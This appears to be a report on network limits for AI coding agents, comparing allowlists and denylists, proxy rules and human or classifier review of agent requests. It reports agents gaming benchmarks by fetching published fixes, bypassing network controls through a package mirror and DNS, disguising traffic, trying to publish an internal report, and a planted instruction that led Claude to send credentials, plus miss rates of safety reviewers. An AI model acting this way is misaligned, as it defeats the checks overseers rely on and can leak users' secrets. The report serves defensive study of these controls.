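These results come from one model, a small set of handwritten tasks and two runs per setup. They show that an agent can completely lose the ability to do an upload task and that a mediator can restore it, but not how often real users need uploads. GitHub may already have useful evidence, since Copilot adds a warning to a pull request when the firewall blocks one of its requests. Researchers could collect these warnings from public repositories and check whether the agent was trying to fetch or send data. They would also need to read the task, because an agent that failed to post a log may have included it in the pull request instead.

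## Is it better to list the allowed hosts or the forbidden ones?

An allowlist blocks any host that nobody has listed, while a denylist lets it through. An allowlist is usually the better choice when the agent can read data whose leak would do serious harm. A denylist makes more sense when a leak would do little harm, or when agents constantly need unfamiliar sites. Neither blocks every dual-use service, because some of the hosts developers need most also let anyone store and share files.

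### The case for an allowlist

An attacker can choose where stolen data goes, so a denylist can include every well-known paste site and still miss a server somebody set up this morning. A denylist of tunnels, paste sites and file-sharing hosts would not have blocked the script in OpenAI's planted bug report.

An agent may also look for another route when no attacker is involved. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training teams of agents, reports that closing one route to a published answer often moved the cheating to another. After the developers removed the fixes from the git history of one set of tasks, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Anyone who writes a list of forbidden routes has to anticipate every such move.

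Mistakes are easier to notice with an allowlist than with a denylist. When an allowlist blocks a legitimate host, the refusal appears in the proxy's log and often in the agent's reply, so somebody can add the host. The list should therefore cause fewer false blocks over time, provided somebody reads the log. A denylist can miss a harmful host for months, because a transfer to that host looks like any other successful request.

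### The case for a denylist

Legitimate work depends on many rarely visited sites, and nobody can list them all in advance. Boundary-Bench's allowlist helped break 17 of the 32 solutions that the researchers had to replace. A denylist of tunnels, paste sites and file-sharing hosts would have affected only the two that used Hugging Face, and then only if the company counted Hugging Face as a file-sharing host.

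A denylist also works fairly well against carelessness. An agent that posts a build log publicly, with no bad intent, will probably pick a popular site, and popular sites are easy to list.

These advantages depend on narrow entries. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested AgentSpec, a tool with handwritten rules against common attack patterns. In one task, the rules missed an add-on that secretly deleted a system file but blocked seven harmless actions, including running Python scripts and editing source files. AgentSpec's rules cover an agent's actions, not hosts, but a denylist with an entry as broad as `*.amazonaws.com` would similarly block many legitimate downloads and still miss every unlisted service.

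### Comparing the expected costs

Either list can refuse an honest request or miss a harmful transfer, so the two can be compared by adding up the cost of both errors:

expected cost = false blocks × cost of each + missed transfers × harm of each

Suppose a company's agents do 100,000 tasks a year, and each false block costs $10 in computing and developer time. The allowlist causes 2,000 false blocks and misses 2 harmful transfers, while the denylist causes 200 and misses 5. These numbers are illustrative, and no published experiment appears to have measured the real ones.

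| Average harm of a missed transfer | Cost with the allowlist | Cost with the denylist | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $22,000 | $7,000 | Denylist |
| $6,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 | Equal |
| $50,000 | $120,000 | $252,000 | Allowlist |

Choosing the allowlist means 1,800 more false blocks, which cost $18,000, and three fewer harmful transfers. It pays off when the average transfer does more than $6,000 of harm:

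break-even harm = cost of a false block × extra false blocks ÷ transfers prevented

The break-even harm depends heavily on the cost of a false block. If agents work overnight and a refusal wastes the whole night, a false block might cost $100, which raises the break-even harm to $60,000. It falls to $300 if a false block costs 50 cents, as it might when the agent usually finds the same file on a permitted host within a minute.

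The better choice also depends on how often anyone tries to steal data. Agents that read only a team's own files might face a tenth as many attacks as agents that handle bug reports from strangers. If both lists then miss a tenth as many transfers, the allowlist prevents only 0.3 more transfers a year than the denylist, and the break-even harm is again $60,000. A company could therefore sensibly use a denylist for one project and an allowlist for another.

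The formula uses the average harm per leak, which a rare disaster can dominate. If 99 leaks in 100 do no damage and the other costs $1 million, the average is $10,000, which is above the original break-even point. A small firm that couldn't survive a $1 million loss should be even more cautious.

Leaks that get past both lists don't affect the choice. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) recounts an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up hosts' addresses. The network filter didn't cover DNS, so changing the list of hosts would not have helped. Switching between the lists also wouldn't stop a leak through a host that both permit. If every attacker used such hosts, the allowlist would prevent no leaks, and the denylist would be the better choice however much harm a leak did.

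### Which dual-use services remain on an allowlist?

Allowlists for developers block services made for quick, anonymous sharing. The default list in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, which Boundary-Bench's list is based on, leaves out tunnel services and dedicated paste sites but permits gist.github.com, `*.amazonaws.com` and storage.googleapis.com. It also permits SourceForge, which hosts files for software projects, and the monitoring company Datadog's log-collection addresses, which exist to receive data.

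OpenAI's preset list for Codex's cloud service is also broad. It includes github.com, google.com and azure.com.

People can also share files through package registries. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that anyone with a free account can publish on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in stressing such risks, but npm does work this way.

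Docker, which makes sandboxes, also warns in *Policies* that allowing github.com gives an agent access to anything on the site, including content uploaded by users. Elsewhere, Docker adds that agents could use such broad domains to send data out.

An allowlist therefore removes only some dual-use services. It blocks an attacker's private server and the best-known anonymous services, but it still permits several sites where anyone with an account can store or publish a file.

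A company can block some of these hosts with little disruption. In Codex, for example, it can permit `*.github.com` and deny gist.github.com, because a denial always overrides a permission, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent then can't open a gist linked in a forum answer, which is a small loss for most work. But *Aegis OS* (2026), which proposes a sandbox for coding agents, notes that an agent with a GitHub login can still create gists through api.github.com, GitHub's interface for programs.

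Removing `*.amazonaws.com` would disrupt more work, because many unrelated projects keep their downloads on Amazon's storage. At least two of the replacement solutions in Boundary-Bench relied on it.

### A team's storage and a stranger's can share a hostname

When an agent opens an encrypted connection, the proxy learns the hostname but not the rest of the address. Google's storage service often puts the customer's name for a storage area, or bucket, in the hidden part. These two addresses look identical to the proxy:

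- `storage.googleapis.com/our-team/build.zip`
- `storage.googleapis.com/a-stranger/build.zip`

The proxy can permit both or refuse both. GitHub poses the same problem, because a repository's owner and name come after the hostname in the URL.

Amazon S3 often puts the bucket's name at the front of the hostname, so an allowlist can permit a single bucket by listing its full hostname. The wildcard `*.amazonaws.com` permits every bucket with such an address, whoever owns it.

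Even checking the full address may not prevent leaks. If a team's own repository is public, anyone can see a password posted there in a comment. An agent may need to read the issues in such a repository but not to post anything there.

### Limiting methods and paths

A proxy that decrypts traffic can distinguish between URLs on the same host. GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers agents in its automated workflows, lets a user turn on this inspection and allow access only to one organisation's repositories.

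The proxy in *Avalon-M1* applies an ordered list of rules on host, path and method, and refuses whatever no rule permits. For tasks in the programming language Go, the public package service also supplied later versions of the task's code, which contained the answer. The proxy therefore blocked the task's own repository and copies of it before allowing the rest of the service, so agents could still install other packages.

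Allowing only HTTP methods that retrieve information would stop ordinary uploads, but it would also stop a good deal of reading. It would block git clones, queries to GitHub's GraphQL interface, which use POST even when they only retrieve data, and npm's check for known vulnerabilities, which sends the registry a list of the installed packages. The limit therefore causes less disruption if it applies only to selected hosts rather than the whole internet. For example, an agent could have read-only access to a storage service and still use POST on GitHub.

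Decryption requires every program in the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate, and a program that accepts only its own list of certificates will fail even on a permitted host. Passwords and access keys also pass through the proxy in readable form, so a flaw in it could expose them. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a sandbox for a single developer that filters only by hostname, which gives coarser control but keeps the proxy from reading the contents of encrypted traffic.

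A company can also apply detailed rules to one important service. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy. The agent can clone and fetch normally, but it can push only to its current working branch and use GitHub's API only for repositories attached to the session. These limits probably prevent it from creating gists through the proxy. Davidovich and colleagues describe no such proxy, so nearly the same list may give weaker protection in Boundary-Bench than in Anthropic's service.

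Those limits block some legitimate downloads. Many command-line tools are available as release files on GitHub, and a setup script that downloads one from an unattached repository gets a 403. The team must then attach the repository or install the tool another way.

### Exact hosts instead of wildcards

Exact hostnames allow finer control without decryption. A team that keeps its files in one S3 bucket can permit that bucket's hostname and remove `*.amazonaws.com`. Every other download from S3 then fails, including those that start on a permitted site and redirect to Amazon, as in Fedele's case. Download sites can also change storage hosts without notice, so an entry may stop working.

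The person writing the list also has to know how the tool interprets each entry, because the same text can permit different hosts:

| Entry | Codex and Docker | GitHub's automated workflows |
|---|---|---|
| `example.com` | Only that host | That host and all its subdomains |
| `*.example.com` | Only its subdomains | That host and all its subdomains |

Copying a list from GitHub's tool to Codex could therefore block hosts by mistake. Copying a list from Codex to GitHub's tool could allow hosts that the original list did not permit.

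Suppose the earlier illustration also included a narrower allowlist of exact hosts, which raised false blocks from 2,000 to 3,000 a year and lowered missed transfers from 2 to 1. The extra false blocks would cost $10,000, so the narrower list would be worth having if the transfer it prevented would have done more than $10,000 of harm. On these numbers, the denylist is cheapest when the average harm per missed transfer is below $6,000, the broad allowlist between $6,000 and $10,000, and the narrow allowlist above $10,000.

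### Internal package mirrors

A company can keep copies of software packages on its own server so that agents can install them without reaching the public registries. Package archives and mirrors were the most common blocked source in Boundary-Bench, so a well-stocked internal mirror could have supplied many of the missing files. If the mirror accepts no uploads from agents, they can't use it to publish anything.

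Legitimate tasks can fail when the mirror lacks a package or has only an old version. A mirror can avoid most of these failures by fetching missing packages on demand, but it then forwards agents' requests to the public internet. Ghosh warns that the Go module proxy, a public service that fetches modules for its callers, can relay data from an agent's workspace. The company would therefore still need to decide which packages the mirror may fetch, and from where.

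The mirror can also have security flaws. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, according to Houlamy and colleagues, agents bypassed network controls by exploiting vulnerabilities in a package mirror they were allowed to reach. An internal mirror reduces the number of outside hosts an agent needs, but the company has to protect the mirror as carefully as the proxy.

### Adding hosts for each project

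A company-wide allowlist tends to grow broad because it has to cover every team's needs, while separate lists for each team can stay shorter. A statistics team could have access to CRAN and a payments team to one tunnel service, with each blocked for all other teams. If other teams almost never need tunnels, that one exception restores most of the usefulness lost by blocking tunnels.

OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example of a single-project profile that lists both permitted and refused domains. GitHub groups hosts by programming language, so a JavaScript project can permit the usual JavaScript registries and leave out the Python ones.

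The drawback is that the first tasks on a project may fail while the list is incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take trial and error. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has a mode that records the requests it would refuse but lets them through. A team could use this mode for a week and then add the hosts that legitimate work required. The proxy blocks nothing during that week, so the trial should involve no sensitive data and no text from strangers.

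Permissions can also change during a task. In some *Avalon-M1* environments, setup runs with broader access, and a tighter policy takes effect before the agent's first command. The system also closes every connection opened under the old policy, which would cut off any running tunnel. The agent can use everything installed during setup, but if it later needs another library, the tighter policy may block the download.

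### Allowing, refusing or asking

A three-way policy allows requests to known hosts, denies requests to forbidden ones and holds all others until someone decides. *Connection Escrow* (2026), a design for agents in company computing clusters, works this way. It checks each request against a list of rules and allows, denies or holds it according to the first rule that matches.

Because the rules are applied in order, a company could first permit its own S3 bucket by hostname, then refuse all other hosts under amazonaws.com, and hold everything else. In Codex, a denial always overrides a permission, so the second rule would also block the company's own bucket.

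In Ghosh's system, a request to an unlisted host can wait up to two minutes for a person to approve it, and at most 16 requests can wait at once. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the user can refuse a request, allow it once, or add a permanent permission. Permanent permissions reduce later questions, but they lengthen the allowlist, and a user tired of being asked may add a broad host.

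Under a three-way policy, a legitimate download from an unfamiliar site is briefly delayed instead of failing, as long as somebody is there to answer the request. If nobody is, the request eventually fails, and the policy works like an allowlist with a delay.

Asking developers about unknown hosts doesn't make the permitted ones safer. If `*.amazonaws.com` is on the allowlist, an agent can upload a file to a stranger's bucket there without triggering a question. A company can prevent this by permitting fewer hosts, but its developers will have more requests to judge. Whether that works better than a plain allowlist depends on how much time each answer takes and how often it is right.

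## What does it cost to review requests instead of refusing them?

Blocking a paste site stops legitimate uploads as well as data theft. The alternative is to review each request as it arrives, either by prompting the developer or by having a second model approve or deny it within seconds. Three-way policies send only requests to unfamiliar hosts for review, but many coding agents send most of their shell commands. Review can let legitimate work through, but it takes attention or computing time, and the reviewer makes mistakes.

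### Asking the developer

Developers approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that during one week the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, stopped to ask about 15.8% of its tool calls, and people said yes 97.1% of the time. At those rates, a session with 200 tool calls would interrupt the developer about 32 times, and the developer would refuse about one request.

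Reviewing a request takes a person only a few seconds. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, timed 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant handling email, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds per action. When a model handled the routine actions, the number of prompts fell by 44%, to 10, but the time fell by only 16%, to 120 seconds. People also blocked some actions that the task required. The group that judged every action allowed 94.1% of the required actions, compared with 96.9% in the group with a model's help.

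At 8 seconds each, 32 prompts take about four minutes. Waiting for the developer to notice the question usually wastes more time, because the agent does nothing in the meantime.

A firm boundary removes many of these prompts. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that allows writing only in the workspace and denies network access by default. The agent can run most commands there without asking, because they can do little damage outside it. The same reduction would cut the 32 prompts to 5. A block can therefore make a few tasks fail while reducing how much review many others need.

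### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic commissioned a study to test whether a 97% approval rate means that nearly all requests are harmless. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

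The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Because the study used only dangerous commands, it can't show how often people or the reviewer would refuse legitimate ones. Willison (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant questions, but notes that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

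Developers pay least attention to the kind of request that a paste site or file-sharing host would trigger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action. The survey found that 36% often approved access to the internet, external services or connected tools without close review, the highest share for any type, compared with 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

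Too many prompts can also lead people to turn off the checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions started with every tool trusted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.

Past approvals are also a poor basis for an allowlist. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that permanently allowed every host a developer had approved could therefore permit hosts that nobody had carefully considered.

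### A reviewer with two stages

Claude Code's automatic reviewer is part of a setting called auto mode. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode unless someone had chosen another, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent can read files and edit those in the project without review. Most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one:

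1. In stage one, the classifier gives a one-word answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If stage one flags the action, the classifier considers the same material again in stage two, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for its own request, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks context. If the agent looked up a computing job's number, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the number is real or invented.

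Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions:

| Error | Test set | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses | 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Misses | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |

Stage two prevented about 810 false blocks in 10,000 calls, but it let through 39 more of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

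Whether stage two is worthwhile depends partly on how rare exfiltration is. If one reviewed call in 10,000 is an exfiltration attempt, then in a million calls stage two prevents about 81,000 false blocks but misses about four more attempts. If each false block costs 5 cents in computing, stage two is worthwhile as long as the average missed attempt does less than about $1,000 of harm.

That threshold is low, but the calculation leaves out interruptions. Auto mode stops and turns to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. With stage one alone, a session with 200 checked calls would average 17 false blocks. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of such sessions would reach 20, and developers would have to answer questions again.

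### Why a false block usually costs one retry

With both stages, the same session averages 0.8 false blocks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ = 55%

In practice, false blocks probably cluster. If a classifier isn't set up to recognize a storage bucket as the company's own, it may refuse every upload to it, so some sessions have several false blocks and more have none than if the blocks occurred at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. That figure includes correct denials, and the sessions may have had far fewer than 200 checked calls.

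A false block rarely ends the task. The agent receives the denial as the result of its command, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without evading the block. Anthropic says a false block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent generally finds another way, but agents in Boundary-Bench often met many refusals in one run. Auto mode may avoid some of these repeated refusals because it denies a command before it starts, so a package installer cannot keep retrying a failed download.

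Retrying doesn't help when the user needs a link to a particular paste site. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode treats a public paste or gist service as outside the user's trusted environment until the user names it. The user can also open a list of recent denials and mark an action for another attempt. In an unattended run, nobody can do either, and Claude Code ends the process when it reaches the denial limit.

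### Is a refused upload a loss?

Anthropic describes two refusals that involved public sharing. In one, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it as a GitHub gist. The classifier blocked the command as exfiltration because the user might have considered the script confidential. In the other, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

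The user lost almost nothing when the agent refused to publish the report, because it belonged on an internal drive and a public copy would not have put it there. The real loss came from the failed upload, which somebody had to fix either way. A benchmark that accepted any working link would still count the refusal as a failure.

The gist is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't describe the script's contents or the user's reaction. The refusal was a false block if the script was harmless and the user didn't mind strangers reading it, but it prevented a leak if the script contained a password or a customer's name. A false block would do much less harm than a leak, because a user who wanted the gist could post it by hand a minute later, while strangers may copy a public post before anyone deletes it.

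Whether sharing is legitimate depends largely on what the user asked for, and a list of hosts doesn't include that information. Boundary-Bench's allowlist permitted gist.github.com, so it would have let the script through. A denylist that included the site would have blocked the gist even if the user had explicitly asked for it. A reviewer can, in principle, distinguish sharing the user requested from sharing they didn't.

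Auto mode now uses this advantage less. By August, Anthropic had put exfiltration in a category that the classifier is never supposed to approve, even at the user's request. A developer who wants to post code to an unlisted site must name the service as trusted, leave auto mode or run the command by hand. For paste sites, review therefore works much like a fixed block with exceptions for trusted services.

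These two incidents are Anthropic's own examples of successful refusals. They can't show how often the classifier stops uploads that users would have welcomed.

### False blocks on harder tasks

The 0.4% rate comes from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, and it rises sharply when requests are ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts that left the task's scope or risk unclear. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones and missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. A vague request to share a log might lead to similar errors, though the study tested server administration, not uploads.

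A reviewer may also lack the information to tell a harmful command from a safe one. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands. In one task of each pair, the tool that the command ran secretly deleted or overwrote a file, while in the other it was harmless. Auto mode, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions, but 62.7% of the dangerous ones still ended in harm. A stricter reviewer that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

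The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an offline container before a model reviews what it did. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. This reduced false blocks to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%. It is less useful for paste sites and file-sharing hosts, because nobody can reliably undo an upload. Caper can show the reviewing model an attempted connection, but the upload can't succeed while the container is offline.

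Better review still reduced the amount of work completed. On SABER, a set of tasks in which the obvious approach can cause harm, the same agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks without review and 48.6% with Caper, while harmful outcomes fell from 19.7% to 6.7%. The drop in safe completions would probably be smaller than 8.8 points in ordinary coding, where fewer requests are dangerous. The median review decision took 3.2 seconds, so reviewing 200 commands would add nearly 11 minutes to a run.

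Anthropic has since made its classifier stricter. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's August post gives no new false-block rate, so it is unclear whether the stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate work.

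### Do developers get more done?

Anthropic reports that at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that have adopted auto mode, users of the mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic's post does not describe how it compared the users, so the figure can't show that auto mode caused the increase. The increase might instead reflect experience, because Anthropic's own data show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and they might submit more code in any mode. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the code.

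Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This measures the attention saved more directly, but longer uninterrupted work is not necessarily more useful. An experiment that randomly assigned developers to a mode and checked the quality of their finished tasks would answer the question better.

### Reviewing only requests that cross a boundary

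OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox without network access by default. *Auto-review* explains that a second agent judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, including network requests that the sandbox has blocked.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate their system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

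In a separate test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. It may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%, since people approve many requests without reading them closely. The 0.9% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the two companies tested different kinds of requests.

The reviews also use computing power. OpenAI says the extra model calls can add to a customer's Codex usage. Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for its classifier in August.

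Limiting review to the boundary can reduce the average loss. A fixed block on paste sites mainly affects tasks that need them, while a reviewer that checks every command can disrupt any task. In the earlier illustration, 1% of tasks needed the blocked service and their success fell by 50 points, for an average loss of 0.5 points. Suppose review reduces that drop to 10 points, but false blocks lower success on the other 99% of tasks by 0.4 points. The average loss is then still about 0.5 points:

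0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.496

If only blocked network requests went to the reviewer, most of the other tasks would be unaffected and the average loss would be close to 0.1 points.

Some harmful transfers look authorised, so review may not catch them. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that seemed to contain ordinary setup instructions but also included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that defences based on the user's intentions can't be relied on here, because the instruction came from the user.

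Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command runs a second, malicious package that steals data, but a reviewer sees only a normal setup step. An egress proxy would stop the theft unless the attacker's server was on the allowlist.

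## What network limits have companies and evaluators set, and on what grounds?

Companies that sell coding agents often keep them offline by default or restrict them to a preset list of hosts. They justify these settings by citing the risk of leaks and what developers commonly need to download. Evaluators and model trainers also restrict network access, mainly to stop agents from finding answers online. No company, evaluator or trainer appears to have published how large a drop in task success it would accept.

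### Default settings in seven products

The settings below come from documentation by OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Docker and Kiro, from Cursor's announcement of version 2.5, and from GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*. The dates show how recent each description is.

| Product | Default access | Preset list | Can users add hosts? | Dual-use services on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud (May 2026) | None after setup | "Common dependencies", 71 domains | Yes | SourceForge |
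| Claude Code cloud (November 2026) | The preset list | Package registries, code hosts and cloud services | Yes | Gists, SourceForge, and storage at Amazon, Google and Cloudflare |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows (May 2026) | Basic infrastructure, such as certificates and Ubuntu packages | Groups of hosts for each language or tool | Yes | None named |
| Cursor 2.5 | Not stated | Cursor's built-in defaults | Yes, and administrators can enforce a list | None named |
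| Docker sandboxes (May 2026) | The user chooses at first start | "Balanced", which covers common development sites | Yes | None named |
| GitLab (November 2026) | Only the local machine and GitLab | Recommended list, off by default | Yes, unless an administrator forbids it | Gists, SourceForge, and storage at Amazon and Google |
| Kiro on the web (October 2026) | Not stated | "Common dependencies", 73 domains | Yes | SourceForge and amazonaws.com |

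None of the seven descriptions names a tunnel service or a dedicated paste site. An allowlist blocks both by leaving them out, so the companies never had to explain the decision. We can't tell whether anyone weighed a developer's need for a tunnel against the risk of allowing one.

In Codex cloud, OpenAI's default is to run a setup script that installs dependencies with internet access, then have the agent work offline. The agent may lose nothing if the script installed everything it needs. But if it discovers halfway through that it needs another library, it can't download it unless the user has turned on internet access.

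A Claude Code user can also store a key for a host, which usually lets the session reach that host even if the session's network setting would otherwise block it. Anthropic's proxy adds the key to requests after they leave the session, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key. A team could use this to give agents access to its own file-sharing service, if the service accepts such a key.

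GitHub also replaces any link to an unlisted domain with "(redacted)" in the text that Agentic Workflows sanitises, because a link's address can carry data out. This would remove links to legitimate pastes on unlisted domains too.

Company-wide settings can accidentally block legitimate hosts. In Cursor, an administrator's allowlist replaces the built-in defaults, so an administrator who enters a single internal host would block the default hosts unless they copied those into the new list. GitLab lets administrators choose whether to add a project's permitted hosts to their own or ignore them. Either way, the project can block more hosts.

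### When the sandbox fails to start

GitLab's sandbox relies on a program made by Anthropic. If that program is missing or can't create the sandbox, GitLab by default runs the agent anyway, which lets the work continue, but with a warning in the log and none of GitLab's network limits. An administrator can require the sandbox, in which case the job fails instead. Even then, a project with its own container image controls which program runs under the sandbox's name, so GitLab can't guarantee that the agent is isolated.

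*Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training agents, reports a similar gap. In a live check, all six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of one component installed the block. Anyone who had used those sandboxes to measure what agents lose when access is blocked would have found no loss.

### Where the preset lists came from

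OpenAI describes its list as domains that developers commonly use to download and build dependencies, and promises to update it based on feedback. Cursor asked users on its forum which domains they wanted in its defaults. Neither company reports how often agents need each host.

Some of the lists share a source. Kiro's 73 domains are the 71 on OpenAI's list plus two that belong to Amazon, which makes Kiro. The two companies also warn of the same four risks in the same order: prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, malware or vulnerabilities, and material with licence restrictions. Both lists include rubyforge.org, a Ruby project-hosting site that closed in 2014, so the hosts were probably not chosen from recent usage logs.

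GitLab's recommended list closely resembles Claude Code's but is narrower in places. Claude Code allows every address under amazonaws.com, while GitLab allows only some, including `*.s3.amazonaws.com`. That entry would still allow uploads to many buckets belonging to strangers. It also omits storage addresses that include a region, such as `bucket.s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com`, so some legitimate downloads would fail.

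Developers notice a failed download far sooner than a risky host, so an allowlist that grows mainly from their feedback will tend to become more useful and less protective.

### OpenAI's own deployment of Codex

In a post on 8 May 2026, OpenAI described how its staff use Codex. Codex can contact expected hosts freely, can't contact forbidden ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The published extract of the configuration permits login.microsoftonline.com and every subdomain of openai.com, and forbids one domain, pastebin.com.

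OpenAI doesn't explain in the post why it singled out Pastebin, a well-known paste site. Without that entry, a request to Pastebin would count as unfamiliar and go for approval, so the agent loses only the requests that a reviewer would have approved. Requests to other paste sites would still go for approval unless OpenAI has listed those sites elsewhere in its configuration.

The same extract restricts web search to OpenAI's cache, so Codex reads saved copies of pages. It could probably read an old forum answer, but a log that a colleague pasted an hour ago is unlikely to be in the cache. Because reading a saved copy sends no request to the original site, an attacker can't collect a secret hidden in the page's address.

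Some actions need no approval. For example, OpenAI's rules let Codex view and list GitHub pull requests outside the sandbox because those commands only read data. The published rules include no such exception for creating a gist.

Administrators enforce the main limits, and users can't override them. OpenAI can still test different configurations for different teams, user groups or environments, so it could in principle compare the work of teams with and without a particular block. The post reports no such comparison.

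#### How OpenAI uses the logs

Codex can record users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of tool calls, and each request that the network proxy allows or denies. OpenAI uses these records for security and day-to-day management.

When security software reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI agent reads the surrounding logs. It checks what the user asked for, what Codex did, who or what approved it, and whether the proxy blocked anything. OpenAI's security team then reviews the agent's analysis to separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real incidents.

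For day-to-day management, OpenAI counts how often the network sandbox blocks a request or asks for approval, and looks for places where the rollout needs tuning. If, for example, agents requested approval 400 times in a week to read pages on the same documentation site, permitting that site would avoid 400 reviews. If the requests were instead for uploads to an unfamiliar file-sharing host, OpenAI would first need to find out what the agents were sending and why.

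The Boundary-Bench results showed that the number of blocks is a poor measure of lost work. OpenAI's logs could support a better measure because they also include the original request and later results. For every task with a blocked request, an analyst could check whether the agent found another way, handed over incomplete work or gave up. The post includes no block counts and no results from such an analysis.

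### How evaluators restrict the network

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, runs its evaluations in a system called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that, by default, an agent's sandbox can reach the other containers in its own test but not the internet. At the "standard" level, a task's own configuration can open access. At the "strict" level, the evaluation's configuration overrides the task's, and must either name each permitted host exactly or open the whole internet.

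METR isolates the sandbox mainly for safety, because it runs code that nobody has checked. METR requires this isolation for cybersecurity evaluations so that agents can't attack outside systems unless the test explicitly includes them.

Hawk's proxy lets agents download from a named host but blocks most uploads. It accepts only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, with almost no content attached. An exception for git lets agents clone and fetch from GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, but not push to them.

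This gives much finer control than a list of hosts, though METR acknowledges that an agent could still hide data in the address or headers of a permitted request. If a task needs an upload, the evaluator can add a rule that permits it for one host and path. Tunnels would be harder to support because the proxy doesn't handle WebSockets or other connection types that tunnel clients commonly use.

Exact names can also cause false blocks. Permitting hf.co, an address for Hugging Face, does not permit the separate servers that deliver its files.

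#### Protecting benchmark scores

Benchmark developers have another reason to restrict access, since agents can look up published answers. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%) with the network open, and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The benchmark's locked setup prevented all of these requests and also refused a request that a Gemini model had disguised as traffic to the model's own server.

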